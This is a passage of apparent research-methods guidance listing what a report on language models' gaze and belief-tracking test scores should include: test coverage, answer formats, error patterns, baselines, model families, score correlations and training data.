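- **What each test covers.** A gaze score might be for eyes alone or for head and eyes together, and a belief score might involve only objects that someone moved. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term content validity for whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of what a test is meant to measure.
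- **How the model took the tests.** This includes the input and answer formats, the wording, whether the model reasoned first, and whether it answered both questions in one conversation.
- **Which wrong answers it gave.** In a scene with three places, the report should give the share of each pair of answers as well as the share of correct ones.
- **What the scores mean.** Readers need the result of guessing, human scores on the same items, and the reliability of each test.
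- **Which models took part.** The report should count families as well as models, calculate margins of error by family, and identify tests on which most models scored near the top or the bottom.
- **How the scores correlate.** It should give correlations within and across formats, before and after removing general ability, and say how it measured general ability.
- **What the models trained on.** Practice on similar gaze pictures or belief stories could raise one score without the other.

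A report on a single model can leave out the correlations and still show that the model does better on one test than the other, but it can't show whether the two tests measure one capacity.
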